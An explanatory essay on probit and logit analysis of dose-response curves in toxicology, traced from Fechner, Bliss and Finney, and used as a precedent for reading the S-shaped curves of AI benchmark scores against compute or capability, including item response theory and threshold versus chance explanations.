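# Tolerance distributions and probit analysis as a precedent for AI benchmark curves

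## Why dose-response curves and benchmark curves are compared

A dose-response curve shows how the share of a population that reacts to a drug, poison or other stimulus changes with the dose each member receives. For poisons the curve is usually S-shaped, or sigmoid. It is almost flat at low doses, steep in the middle, and almost flat again once nearly every animal dies. Biologists and statisticians brought probit analysis, a statistical method for fitting such curves, into general use in the 1930s. They explained the shape by supposing that each animal has its own lethal threshold and that these thresholds vary across the population. A rising dose would then pass a few thresholds at first, then many, then the last few.

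AI benchmarks produce curves of much the same shape. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks (its items), and a model's score is the percentage of them that it solves. Researchers plot the scores of many models against training compute, the amount of calculation used to make each model, or against some broader measure of capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the relationship between scores and compute as roughly sigmoidal and connect the steepness of a benchmark's curve with how widely its tasks differ in difficulty. Toxicologists similarly explain the steepness of a dose-response curve by how widely lethal thresholds differ among the organisms tested.

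### How a bioassay works

A bioassay measures the strength of a substance by its effect on living things. Pharmacologists have assayed insulin by the fall in blood sugar of injected rabbits, and the heart drug digitalis by deaths among injected cats. Chemical analysis often cannot replace a bioassay. Finney (1952) points out in *Probit Analysis* that a manufacturer can make an insecticide to an exact chemical specification and still not know what it will do to insects.

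In 1935 the American biologist Chester Bliss published *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, which set out the procedure for poisons in enough detail for biologists with little training in statistics to follow. The experimenter divides a stock of insects into batches, gives each batch a different dose, and later counts the dead. When the percentage killed in each batch is plotted against the dose, the points form an S-shaped curve.

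Ideally, the experimenter would find the smallest dose that kills each insect. Bliss called this the individual lethal dose; the more general term, which also covers responses other than death, is tolerance. Measuring it in whole animals is usually impossible, because an insect that dies at a given dose might have died at half of it, and a survivor might have needed only slightly more. The experimenter can observe only which insects in a batch die at a given dose, meaning their tolerances are at or below it, and which survive, meaning their tolerances are above it.

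Finney works through an example in which the entomologist tested rotenone, an insecticide from plant roots, on chrysanthemum aphids. The last column adds the logit (explained below), calculated from the same counts.

| Rotenone (mg per litre) | Aphids in batch | Affected | Per cent | Log₁₀ of concentration | Probit | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 50 | 6 | 12 | 0.41 | 3.82 | −1.99 |
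| 3.8 | 48 | 16 | 33 | 0.58 | 4.56 | −0.69 |
| 5.1 | 46 | 24 | 52 | 0.71 | 5.05 | 0.09 |
| 7.7 | 49 | 42 | 86 | 0.89 | 6.08 | 1.79 |
| 10.2 | 50 | 44 | 88 | 1.01 | 6.18 | 1.99 |

A further 49 aphids got the spray without the rotenone, and all of them survived.

The response here is quantal, meaning all-or-none: each aphid was counted as either affected (dead, dying, or unable to walk more than a few steps) or unaffected. The dose is the amount of the stimulus, in this case a concentration between 2.6 and 10.2 mg per litre. At 5.1 mg per litre, 24 of the 46 aphids were affected. If every aphid has a fixed tolerance, then about 52% of them had tolerances at or below that dose. A cumulative distribution curve shows the share of tolerances at or below each dose. The dose at which that share is one half is the median effective dose, or ED50, which toxicologists call the LD50 when the response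 is death. Finney's line through the aphid data gives an ED50 of about 4.9 mg per litre (a logarithm of 0.687).

Probits are used to turn S-curves into straight lines, which are easier to fit, particularly by hand. If 38 of 40 beetles die, mortality is 95%. In a normal distribution, 95% of the area lies below a point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Bliss added 5 to avoid negative numbers, so the probit of 95% is 6.645 and the probit of 50% is 5. If tolerances are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale of dose, as Bliss had biological and empirical reasons to expect, then probits plotted against log dose fall on a straight line.

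The logit does the same for a slightly different S-curve, the logistic. It is the natural logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)). With 38 deaths and 2 survivors, the odds of death are 19 to 1 and the logit is 2.94. Statisticians now use the term "link function" for any transformation meant to turn such an S-curve into a straight line. The 88% in the bottom row of the table becomes 6.18 under the probit link and 1.99 under the logit link, and both columns rise fairly steadily with log concentration.

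The slope of the line provides information that the ED50 does not. If thresholds explain the curve, the slope is the reciprocal of the standard deviation of the log tolerances. Between the first row and the last, the probit rises by 2.36 and the log concentration by 0.60, so the slope is about 4 and the standard deviation is about a quarter of a log unit, or a factor of nearly 1.8 in concentration. The flour beetles in Bliss's worked example, which spent five hours in carbon disulphide gas, varied far less in tolerance. Over the upper range of concentrations, 9% more gas was enough to raise the kill by a whole probit, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 84%. When two preparations give parallel lines, their relative potency, which is the ratio of the doses that produce the same effect, is the same at every level of response.

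### From lifted weights to poisons

The method was used in psychophysics, the study of the link between stimulus and sensation, before it was used on insects. Finney credits its invention to the German scholar Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 was studying how well people can tell which of two weights is heavier. The share of right answers rose with the difference between the weights. Fechner suggested converting each share into a distance along a normal curve, and he expected these distances to form a straight line when plotted against the difference. Later psychophysicists refined the fitting. Müller saw in 1879 that the conversion makes some points more reliable than others, and Urban corrected Müller's statistical weights in 1909 and 1910 to allow for chance variation in the original answers. Psychophysicists called the critical level of a stimulus the threshold, or limen, and Finney uses "tolerance"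 for the same quantity in toxicology.

Toxicologists had been rating poisons by a "minimal lethal dose", as if one dose killed all the animals of a species and a slightly smaller dose killed none. In 1927 the pharmacologist J. W. Trevan objected that anyone who had tested poisons knew this to be false, and he proposed the median lethal dose instead. He also calculated how unreliable small batches can be. If two doses would kill 25% and 75% of the whole population, and each is tested on five animals, the stronger dose kills more animals than the weaker one in only 92% of such trials.

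John Gaddum, a British pharmacologist who had worked under Trevan, published a report in 1933 that converted percentages into "normal equivalent deviations" and plotted them against log dose. Bliss independently developed a similar scheme and introduced the word probit in 1934. He first divided the range from 0.01% to 99.99% into ten units. After seeing Gaddum's report, he redefined the probit as Gaddum's deviation plus 5. The statistician R. A. Fisher then showed how to use batches in which every animal or none had died, for which the probit is infinite. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, finds no major innovation in Gaddum's or Bliss's papers, but thinks a standard method and vocabulary emerged with them. This school was at its height when Finney's textbook was first published in 1947.

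Edwin Wilson and Jane Worcester applied the logistic curve to bioassay in 1943. In 1944 Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, argued for using it instead of the normal curve and coined the word "logit" by analogy with "probit". Other statisticians derided the word, and Berkson campaigned provocatively against the established methods for decades. Cramer counted articles in the main English-language statistical journals and found 50 with the word "probit" and 15 with "logit" in 1950–54, compared with 127 with "probit" and 311 with "logit" in 1990–94. He attributes the change mostly to the logit's usefulness outside bioassay.

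### Items in the place of animals

To carry the threshold explanation over to AI, one matches the parts of the two experiments as follows.

| Bioassay | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Animal | Item |
| Tolerance | Difficulty |
| Dose, usually as a logarithm | Log training compute, or a capability score |
| Death | Correct answer |
| Percentage killed | Percentage solved |
| ED50 | Compute or capability at which a model solves half the items |

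In the table, the model corresponds to the poison and the benchmark items to the animals. A stronger model solves more items, as a stronger dose kills more insects, and a hard item is like an insect with a high tolerance. These roles are easy to reverse, because a benchmark tests the model, and readers may match it with the animal that receives the poison in a bioassay. The match is inexact in places, since compute goes into the model rather than the items, and nobody picks benchmark items at random from a known stock, as an experimenter picks insects.

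The comparison can also treat task length as the dose and one model's success rate as the response. In a 2025 study for the evaluation group METR, Kwa and colleagues measured tasks by how long they take a human, then estimated the task length at which an AI model's success rate falls to a chosen level. Success falls as tasks get longer, so the S-curve slopes downward. If the chosen level is 50%, the resulting "time horizon" corresponds to an ED50. The closest precedent is probably Fechner's experiment, in which one person judges many pairs of weights, rather than Bliss's work with batches of beetles.

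Ho and colleagues computed a capability score for each model from its benchmark results and compared it with the model's time horizon. A straight line between the score and the logarithm of the horizon fitted well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). On that line, a score one unit higher corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long. So a model that counts as a large dose in the first drawing tends to have a high ED50 in the second.

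### Item response theory

Psychologists had put test questions into this framework long before anyone had an AI model to test. In 1942 Ferguson used the psychophysicists' method to choose items for mental tests, and in 1944 Finney ran a probit analysis on Ferguson's data. The family of models that grew out of such work is item response theory, which gives the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. Its basic formula today is usually the logistic one:

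P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If a is 1, a test-taker whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance. The logit of P is a(θ − b), which is linear in ability.

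The early form used the normal curve instead. Lawley (1943), in *On Problems connected with Item Selection and Test Construction*, followed Ferguson in modeling the chance of success as Φ((θ − b)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a small s means the item discriminates sharply. He called the difficulty b the "limen of the item", a term from psychophysics. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, built a fuller theory on the same curve and recommended "standard methods of probit analysis" for finding each item's values, citing Finney. He confined the formula to questions that nobody can get right by guessing.

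Lawley also went from single items to the whole test, which is the step that matters for benchmarks. Suppose that all the items have the same s, and that their difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean B and standard deviation d. A person of ability θ can then expect to get this share of the items right:

expected share = Φ((θ − B) / √(s² + d²))

This is again an S-curve, and its width depends on how much the items differ in difficulty (d²) and how gradually each item's own curve rises (s²). Lawley estimated both for a 100-item intelligence test that 249 children of about eleven had taken, and got 0.44 for d² and 1.26 for s². Differences in difficulty therefore made up only about a quarter of the total. Someone who read the slope of the overall curve as the spread of difficulties would have estimated that spread at nearly twice its true size.

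Ho and colleagues use a logistic formula of the same kind, but apply it to whole benchmarks, with one difficulty and one slope for each. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They interpret the slope as the spread of task difficulty, which is exact only if each task's own curve is very steep, so that a model of given capability either solves the task or fails it. The curves for the children in Lawley's study were far less steep than that. Benchmark totals alone cannot show whether the curves are steep enough for AI models, because the formula for the total contains only the sum of two quantities, the spread of difficulty across tasks and the gradualness of each task's own curve.

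There are three views of what such an S-curve represents. In the threshold explanation, each individual has a fixed tolerance, and the curve is the cumulative distribution of those tolerances. In the chance explanation, each individual responds with a probability that rises with the dose, so even a population of identical individuals would produce an S-curve. In the third view, the curve is a convenient description of how the response rate depends on the dose, and researchers can fit and use it without assuming anything particular about the individuals.

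## The view that thresholds differ between individuals

Animals of one species differ in size, weight and most other measurable traits, so they presumably also differ in how much poison they can survive. According to the threshold explanation, this variation is the sole cause of the S-curve. Bliss called the curve "primarily descriptive of the variation in susceptibility between the individuals of a population". By 1948 statisticians took the idea for granted. Finney and Stevens described the problem behind such experiments as estimating the distribution of individual tolerances, and they listed the detonation of explosives alongside insecticides as a field where it arises.

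### From thresholds to a straight line

If every insect in a stock has a fixed tolerance, the percentage killed is a running total of the tolerances up to the dose. Finney writes this for a tolerance distribution of any shape, f, as

P(dose) = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = 0 up to the dose

The curve is steep at doses where many insects have their tolerances and flat where few do.

Now suppose that the logarithms of the tolerances follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. An insect dies at log dose x if its own log tolerance is x or less. The share of a normal population that lies below x depends only on how many standard deviations x is from the mean, so

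P = Φ((x − m)/s)

The probit undoes Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, and adds 5:

probit of P = 5 + (x − m)/s

This is a straight line with slope 1/s that reaches 50% killed at x = m. A toxicologist can therefore estimate the centre and spread of the tolerances by counting dead insects in batches, without observing any individual tolerance. Gaddum (1933), in *Methods of biological assay depending on a quantal response*, gave the reciprocal of the slope, which estimates s, its own symbol. For the flour beetles in carbon disulphide, Bliss's line has a slope of 25.5 and passes 50% at a log concentration of 1.779. The median tolerance is therefore 60 mg per litre, and the standard deviation is 0.039 log units.

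Any curve that rises from 0 to 100% without dipping can be read as the running total of some distribution of tolerances. If the probit line is bent, one can always conclude that the tolerances have an unusual distribution, so the shape of a single curve cannot refute the threshold explanation. The explanation does more than redescribe the curve only if there are independent reasons to expect one distribution rather than another, or evidence about individual animals.

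### Why a normal curve, and why logarithms

Before looking at any data, Bliss had two reasons to expect susceptibility to be normally distributed. First, susceptibility is a biological characteristic, and many such characteristics are roughly normal. Second, if an animal dies when a certain proportion of its cells die, then its susceptibility depends on the average susceptibility of its essential cells. Averages of many varied quantities tend towards a normal distribution even when the quantities themselves have a very lopsided one, so he expected susceptibility to vary normally between animals regardless of how it varied between cells.

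The argument from cells explains the shape of the tolerance distribution better than its width. If each animal's tolerance were the average of a million cells drawn independently from the same population, the spread between animals would be a thousandth of the spread between cells, and nearly all the animals would die at about the same dose. Some cause, perhaps age, feeding or inheritance, must make all the cells of one animal hardier than those of another, and averaging over cells does not show how such causes vary.

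Probits plotted against the plain dose nearly always followed a bent line, steep at first and then flatter, which also seemed to count against a normal distribution. Bliss questioned the dose scale rather than the distribution. Francis Galton had pointed out in 1879 that living things often vary by proportions rather than by equal steps. If whatever determines susceptibility varies in this way, tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 mg are evenly spaced, as they appear on a logarithmic scale. Trevan (1927) had plotted mortality against the plain dose for digitalis on frogs and for three poisons on mice. He and others later showed that percentages plotted against log dose often form a symmetrical S, as a normal distribution of log tolerances requires. Bliss reported that probits plotted against log dose gave a straight line in the great majority of cases tested.

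A ready explanation for the logarithm was at hand, and Bliss distrusted it. The Weber-Fechner law of psychophysics holds that a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, and one could treat poisoning as another instance. He objected that this would imply that tissues take up poison in direct proportion to its concentration in the dose, for which he knew of no evidence. He looked instead at how uptake depends on dose, and considered two standard formulas for adsorption, the binding of a substance to a surface. The simplest version of the chemist Irving Langmuir's formula is

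y/(100 − y) = kx

where x is the concentration, y is uptake as a percentage of the maximum, and k is a constant. Under this formula uptake climbs from 20% to 80% as the concentration rises 16-fold, and over that range it is very nearly a straight line against log concentration. Suppose, then, that the lethal amount inside the tissues varies normally from animal to animal, as the argument from cells would suggest. An experimenter who knows only the concentration outside would find tolerances that look normal on a log scale. The other formula, Freundlich's, makes log dose a linear function of log uptake, so under it the need for logarithms would remain unexplained.

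Experiments of the time could hardly decide between these accounts. In *The mode of action of drugs on cells*, Clark (1933) drew one curve from the Weber-Fechner law and one from each adsorption formula, choosing the constants to bring the curves close together. Over most of the range they agreed to within 5% of the maximum effect, and pharmacologists could seldom measure more accurately than that. Finney later thought that simpler analysis was enough to justify the log scale. He also mentioned Parker-Rhodes's work on fungus spores, which gave reasons to expect tolerances to be normally distributed on a fractional power of concentration rather than on its logarithm.

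Even Bliss's own worked example, the beetle data, does not fit a single normal distribution. At the higher concentrations, the points scattered about his line no more than chance would produce. But the two lowest concentrations killed more beetles than that line predicts, and below a kill of about a third, the slope was less than half its value higher up. Bliss called such breaks frequent and did not try to explain this one, though he thought that in general weak doses might act on the animal differently from strong ones. He quoted a private comment from Clark that the break suggested a curve affected both by individual variation and by some relationship between concentration and the amount of action. On that reading, the slope does not measure only how animals differ.

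A second set of beetle data raises a similar doubt. H. H. Shepard had used the same species and the same gas and found nearly the same median lethal dose, but a significantly wider spread. Bliss suspected that Shepard had pooled many experiments done over a long period. If the average susceptibility of the stock had drifted by 10 to 15% in that time, the beetles alive on any one day might have been as uniform as those in the first set. That drift would exceed the standard deviation of the first set, which was about 9% in concentration. So an estimate of s can include changes in the stock over time as well as differences between its members.

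### How a probit line is fitted

Drawing a line through the probits by eye is often good enough, but it leaves open how much each batch should count. Maximum likelihood, R. A. Fisher's general method of estimation, settles this by choosing the m and s that make the observed deaths most probable. If r insects die out of n at log dose x, and they respond independently, the probability of that result is proportional to

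P^r × (1 − P)^(n − r), with P = Φ((x − m)/s)

The statistician multiplies these terms together for all the batches and looks for the m and s that make the product largest.

A computer now does this directly. Bliss and Finney had to approach the answer by a series of straight-line fits:

1. Plot the probits against log dose and draw a provisional line by eye.
2. Read the expected kill for each batch from that line, and give the batch a weight of n × z²/(P(1 − P)), where z is the height of the normal curve at that point.
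3. Replace each observed probit with a "working probit", which allows for the curvature of the transformation.
4. Fit a weighted straight line to the working probits.
5. If the new line differs much from the provisional one, put it in place of that line and repeat from step 2.

Probit analysis gives the most weight to batches with a kill rate near 50%. To estimate a probit with the same precision, an experimenter needs three times as many animals at a 95% kill rate as at 50%, and nearly ten times as many at 99%.

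The provisional line is most needed for batches with no survivors, because their probit is infinite. In an appendix to Bliss's paper, Fisher replaced the infinite probit with a value somewhat above the line's prediction. At one concentration where every beetle died, the line predicted a probit of 7.03 and the calculation used 7.45. Fisher warned that leaving such batches out would lead people to expect too many survivors.

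For the aphids sprayed with rotenone, maximum likelihood gives nearly the same results as the line Finney drew by eye. It raises the slope from 4.01 to 4.18, lowers the estimated standard deviation of the log tolerances from 0.25 to 0.24, and moves the ED50 from 4.86 to 4.85 mg per litre. From the line drawn by eye, Finney expected 45.2, 39.1, 24.8, 16.2 and 6.8 affected aphids in the five batches, from the strongest spray to the weakest. The actual counts all fell within three aphids of these numbers, well within the range of chance. He put the true ED50 between 4.4 and 5.4 mg per litre, with 95% confidence.

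This close agreement supports the formula for P. It is weaker evidence for tolerances, because the likelihood contains only the probability of death at each dose. Any other process that produced the same probabilities would fit the aphid data just as well.

### Cats and digitalis

Measuring the tolerance of one animal at a time would give more direct evidence. Pharmacologists did this with digitalis, a drug that comes from foxglove leaves. In the "cat method", as Finney describes it, the experimenter runs the drug slowly into a vein of an anaesthetised cat until the animal dies. The amount given by then is the cat's tolerance. One can then average the tolerances and study their spread without using probits.

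Researchers tested digitalis on cats for the practical reason that the leaf varied so much in strength. *De betrouwbaarheid van physiologische ijkingen* (de Lind van Wijngaarden, 1925), a Dutch thesis on the reliability of biological assays, lists samples that the Utrecht laboratory had examined over five years, with strengths from 2.1 to 6.4 on a scale based on frogs' hearts. One chemical test relied on a blue colour, but the drug's breakdown products also produced it, so spoiled leaves could pass as fresh.

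The Utrecht laboratory used a version of the cat method Hatcher and Brody devised in America. They had found that about 0.1 mg of ouabain, a pure drug with the same action, per kilogram of body weight stops a cat's heart. To test an unknown powder, the experimenter injected roughly half its expected lethal dose, waited 20 minutes, and then slowly added ouabain until the heart stopped. If this took 0.04 mg per kilogram, the powder had supplied the other 60% of the lethal dose. The calculation assumes that every cat needs the same total per kilogram, so it underestimates the powder's strength if the cat is hardy and overestimates it if the cat is delicate.

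Because de Lind van Wijngaarden was measuring the powder, he treated the differences between cats as a source of error. His laboratory obtained about 5 kg of each of three powders and tested them on a very large number of cats, enough, he wrote, to give a good picture of how individual animals differ in sensitivity. The National Institute for Medical Research in London then tested the same powders on cats. Under the threshold explanation, these differences between animals produce the S-curve.

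The cat experiments partly support the explanation, because they show that an animal's response can have a definite end point on the dose scale and that animals treated alike reach it at different doses. However, the dose also depends on the procedure. Finney notes that if the drug takes time to act, more of it runs in before the heart stops, so the measured tolerance is too high. It is also uncertain whether a cat would die from the same amount given quickly.

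Later experiments confirm that the rate matters. Parsons and Summers (1971), in *Cat assay for the emetic action of digitalis and related glycosides*, gave conscious cats a constant infusion, anaesthetised each one as soon as it vomited, and continued at the same rate until the heart stopped. This gave two thresholds for each cat, one for vomiting and one for cardiac arrest. Both tended to be higher when the infusion was very slow or very fast. Kimura, Bartels and Holck, in *Effect of the anesthetic and the rate of injection of digitalis*, tested different dilutions on groups of 12 cats, half of the groups under urethane and half under ether. The lethal dose was smallest at an intermediate dilution, which they calculated to be the same for both anaesthetics.

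A cat's tolerance to digitalis therefore depends on how the drug is given. It may also vary from day to day, but the measurement kills the cat, so nobody can find out whether it would have died at the same dose a week earlier. Finney defined tolerance for a subject "under controlled conditions" and thought it likely to change from one occasion to another. This weakens the claim that the spread in tolerances consists only of lasting differences between individuals, though it leaves open how large the changes are.

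### Benchmark items with thresholds

In the AI version, every benchmark item has a threshold of training compute, measured in FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations). If these thresholds are normally distributed on a log scale and centred on 10²⁴ FLOP, the formula used for the aphids also gives the expected scores.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score if the spread (s) is one order of magnitude | Score if the spread is half an order |
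|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 16% | 2% |
| 10²⁴ | 50% | 50% |
| 10²⁵ | 84% | 98% |
| 10²⁶ | 98% | over 99.9% |

Halving the spread doubles the slope of the probit line. If a developer needs 100 times as much compute to go from 16% to 84% with the original spread, ten times as much is enough after halving it.

Differing thresholds would also explain why the curve flattens at the top. On a 1,000-item benchmark with the wider spread, models pass 341 thresholds as compute rises from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 136 with the next tenfold increase. Fewer items have thresholds in that range, so the score can rise more slowly even if the models are improving as fast as before.

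Ho and colleagues also read the slope as the spread of task difficulty, although they arrive at the S-curve by another route. They begin by supposing that a benchmark score rises in a straight line with a model's capability, except where the benchmark is so hard that the model scores 0% or so easy that it scores 100%. They then round off the two corners with a logistic curve. The straight ramp is already equivalent to a threshold model, because it is what one gets when item thresholds are spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value. Their formula is

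score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is its slope. If each task has a sharp threshold, the thresholds follow a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of π/(α√3), or about 1.8/α.

Two hypothetical benchmarks might both have a difficulty of 2.0 on the capability scale, where GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, in its "high" setting, is at 2.65. The first has a slope of 4, so the difficulty of its tasks has a standard deviation of about 0.45. GPT-4 would score 17% on it and GPT-5 93%. The second has a slope of 2 and twice the standard deviation, and the same models would score 31% and 79%. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year. At that rate, the best score would take about a year and a half to rise from 16% to 84% on the first benchmark and about three years on the second.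 On the threshold reading, a benchmark stays informative for longer when its tasks vary more in difficulty.

The slopes have no absolute size, because doubling every slope and halving every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one benchmark, the commonsense reasoning test WinoGrande, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. A benchmark with a slope of 4 therefore has a quarter of WinoGrande's spread. In a bioassay, by contrast, the spread is measured in units that have meaning outside the experiment. For example, a standard deviation of 0.24 in log dose is a factor of about 1.7 in the concentration of rotenone.

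Ho and colleagues also fit their curves differently from the toxicologists, using ordinary least squares with a small penalty to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. This method gives an error of five percentage points the same weight at 50% as at 95%, regardless of how many items the score is based on. In probit analysis, a batch of 500 insects counts ten times as much as a batch of 50 at the same dose. A long benchmark would similarly count for more than a short one if the aim were to recover a distribution of item thresholds.

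The formula describes each model with one number, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is only an approximation. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models do the opposite. The approximation is still fairly good, with an average R² of 0.81 for predictions on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But an item cannot have a single threshold for all models if coding is relatively easy for some model families and not for others. Toxicologists would likewise expect that an insect that resists one poison well may be sensitive to another that acts on a different organ.

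### What the thresholds predict

The threshold explanation can give a reason to expect two poisons' curves to be parallel, whereas fitting a curve to one set of scores, without any view about its cause, gives no particular reason to expect this. If one poison acts in the same way as another but is three times as strong, every insect's tolerance to it is a third as large, so all the log tolerances shift by the same amount and their spread stays the same. Finney reports that poisons with similar physiological effects often have nearly equal spreads, even when their median lethal doses are far apart. This is only modest support for the threshold explanation, because a poison that behaves like a more concentrated form of another will give a parallel curve whatever the cause of the S-shape.

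Finney advises experimenters to reduce variability by using a specially bred strain of rats and matching the batches for sex and age. If differences between individual thresholds fully explain the curve's slope, each of these measures should make the curve steeper, and perfectly uniform rats would give a vertical jump from 0 to 100%.

The equivalent for a benchmark is to sort the items by difficulty. In the earlier example, the 1,000 items are centred on 10²⁴ FLOP, with a spread of one order of magnitude. If researchers split them into an easier and a harder half, a model at 10²³ FLOP should solve 32% of the easier half and none of the harder half. A model at 10²⁴ FLOP should solve all of the easier half and still none of the harder half. Researchers would have to sort the items with one set of models and draw the curves with another. Otherwise lucky successes would move items into the easier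 half and help produce the predicted pattern.

The explanation also predicts that, on a single scale of difficulty, a stronger model should solve every item that a weaker one solves. Suppose one model solves 50% of 1,000 items and another solves 84%. If thresholds are fixed, the weaker model should solve no items that the stronger one misses. Identical individuals that respond by chance can also produce an S-curve. In that case, if all the items were equally hard and the two models' successes were independent, the weaker model would solve about 80 items that the stronger one misses. The total scores would be the same under both explanations, so researchers need the results for each item to tell them apart. The fairest comparison would use models from one family that differ only in training compute, because a weaker model with a different speciality would solve some items that the stronger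 one misses even if every threshold were sharp.

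## The view that chance acts within each individual

In *The Individual Tolerance Concept Is Not the Sole Explanation*, Newman and McCloskey (2000) call the chance explanation the stochasticity hypothesis and test it on fish. They imagine a population living below a source that repeatedly releases a poison at the concentration that kills half of them, with time to recover between releases. Both explanations predict that the first release kills half the population. If fixed tolerances determine who dies, later releases kill almost nobody, because every survivor has a tolerance above that concentration. If deaths are due to chance, each later release kills half of those still alive, leaving 25% of the original population after the second release and 12.5% after the third.

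### The one-hit model

The simplest chance model supposes that one effective event, or hit, is enough to kill. Each small portion of the dose has the same small chance of causing that event, whatever the other portions do. Divide a dose d into n equal portions, and let each one kill with probability kd/n, where k measures the strength of the poison. An animal survives all of them with probability

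(1 − kd/n)^n

As the portions get smaller and more numerous, this approaches exp(−kd). The probability of death is therefore

P = 1 − exp(−kd)

With k = 1, doses of 0.1, 0.69 and 3 kill about 10%, 50% and 95% of the animals. Plotted against the dose itself, the curve is steepest at zero and flattens from there. It becomes S-shaped on a logarithmic dose axis. Raising the dose from 0.001 to 0.01 adds less than one percentage point to the death rate, from 0.01 to 0.1 about 9 points, from 0.1 to 1 another 54, and from 1 to 10 the remaining 37. The S is slightly asymmetric, because it is steepest where 63% of the animals die rather than 50%.

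Changing k shifts this curve along the log axis but cannot change its steepness, so raising the kill from 16% to 84% always takes about 10.5 times the dose. For the same increase, Finney's aphids needed only about three times the concentration of rotenone, and Bliss's beetles about 1.2 times the concentration of gas, so a single hit cannot account for either result.

If an animal dies only after its fourth hit, raising mortality from 16% to 84% takes 2.8 times the dose, which is close to the figure for the aphids. The table compares Finney's counts with his own line, which assumes normally distributed tolerances, and with a four-hit model. The four-hit model assumes that all the aphids are identical and uses an ED50 of 4.85 mg per litre.

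| Rotenone (mg per litre) | Affected | Normal tolerances | Identical aphids, four hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 12% | 14% | 14% |
| 3.8 | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| 5.1 | 52% | 54% | 54% |
| 7.7 | 86% | 80% | 83% |
| 10.2 | 88% | 90% | 95% |

The four-hit model does worse at the strongest spray, where it predicts 47 affected aphids out of 50 but the count was 44. Over all five batches, however, chance would often produce a misfit at least as large. A model with identical aphids therefore explains the counts about as well as one with varied aphids. The beetle counts are harder to explain this way, because each beetle would have to take well over a hundred hits.

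The exponential formula also comes out of ordinary chemistry. Andersen, Lutz and colleagues (2006), in *Dose-Incidence Modeling*, consider a poison that destroys an essential molecule in the cell by reacting with it. If C is the concentration of the poison and T the amount of the target molecule left, then

dT/dt = −k × C × T

so every intact molecule runs the same risk at any moment. The total exposure, added up over time, equals the dose divided by the rate at which the body clears the poison. Solving the equation gives the share of the target destroyed as 1 − exp(−k′d), where k′ is the reaction constant divided by the clearance.

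This is the one-hit formula, but it gives a share of molecules rather than of animals. In a cell with millions of target molecules, the chance events average out, so identical cells all lose almost exactly the predicted share. Each cell therefore has a graded response that rises smoothly. Predicting a count of deaths requires another assumption, either that damage gives each animal a certain chance of dying or that each animal has a level of damage it cannot survive.

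### The logistic curve from mass action

Many drugs act by binding reversibly to receptors, which are molecules on or in the cell that trigger a response when occupied. By the law of mass action, the rate of binding is proportional to the concentration of the drug and to the number of free receptors. Let d be the concentration and y the share of receptors occupied. If n drug molecules have to bind together, new bindings occur at the rate a × dⁿ × (1 − y), and occupied receptors release the drug at the rate b × y. The two rates are equal at equilibrium, so

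y = dⁿ / (dⁿ + Kⁿ)

where K is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, and Kⁿ = b/a. This is the Hill equation. With n = 1 it is the same as Langmuir's formula for adsorption, which Bliss had considered as a reason for using log dose.

The odds that a given receptor is occupied are y/(1 − y) = (d/K)ⁿ. Taking logarithms gives

logit of y = n × (ln d − ln K)

which is a straight line in log dose with slope n. The logistic curve therefore follows from the kinetics without any distribution of tolerances, and Berkson drew on physico-chemical arguments of this kind when he defended the logit. For the aphids, the logit rises by about 2.9 for each unit of ln d, so a Hill equation with n close to 3 would describe them.

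Here too the formula gives the share of receptors that are occupied. It becomes a death rate among identical animals if whether an animal dies depends on one receptor, or a few, being occupied at a critical moment. This may be plausible for a bacterium or a single cell, but it is much less plausible for a cat, whose heart has so many receptors that equal doses should leave identical cats in nearly identical states.

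### Susceptibility on top of a mechanism

A chemical derivation of the dose-response curve can also go together with fixed thresholds. Lutz, Lutz and Andersen (2006), in *Dose-Incidence Relationships Derived from Superposition of Distributions of Individual Susceptibility*, take cells that divide when a growth hormone occupies enough of their receptors. Occupancy follows the mass-action formula with n = 1. Each cell divides once occupancy reaches its own required level, and these levels are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of cells that divide is

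P = Φ((d/(d + K) − μ)/σ)

In their example K = 1, μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.17. Doses of 0.5, 1 and 2 produce occupancies of 33%, 50% and 67%, and about 16%, 50% and 84% of the cells divide. The base-10 logarithms of these doses are evenly spaced, at −0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the curve is symmetrical on a log axis.

This is essentially Bliss's argument from Langmuir's formula, but Lutz and colleagues also calculated that a normal curve on the log scale fits almost perfectly when the average cell needs 50% occupancy, and worse when it needs much more or much less. If the average cell needs only 20%, a normal distribution on the plain dose scale fits better. When Andersen and colleagues replaced mass action with the exponential formula for destroyed molecules, the log scale worked best at an average requirement of 63%. Both percentages are where the mechanistic curve is steepest against log dose and hence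 nearly straight.

Lutz and colleagues also tried a mechanism in which damage to a cell's protein is proportional to the dose. The death rate still followed an S-curve, because they had assumed a spread of tolerances. They concluded that the tolerance distribution largely determines the curve's shape. That conclusion holds within their model, where two cells with the same requirement always respond alike, but they did not test this assumption against a version in which response is partly random.

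### One survival model with both explanations inside it

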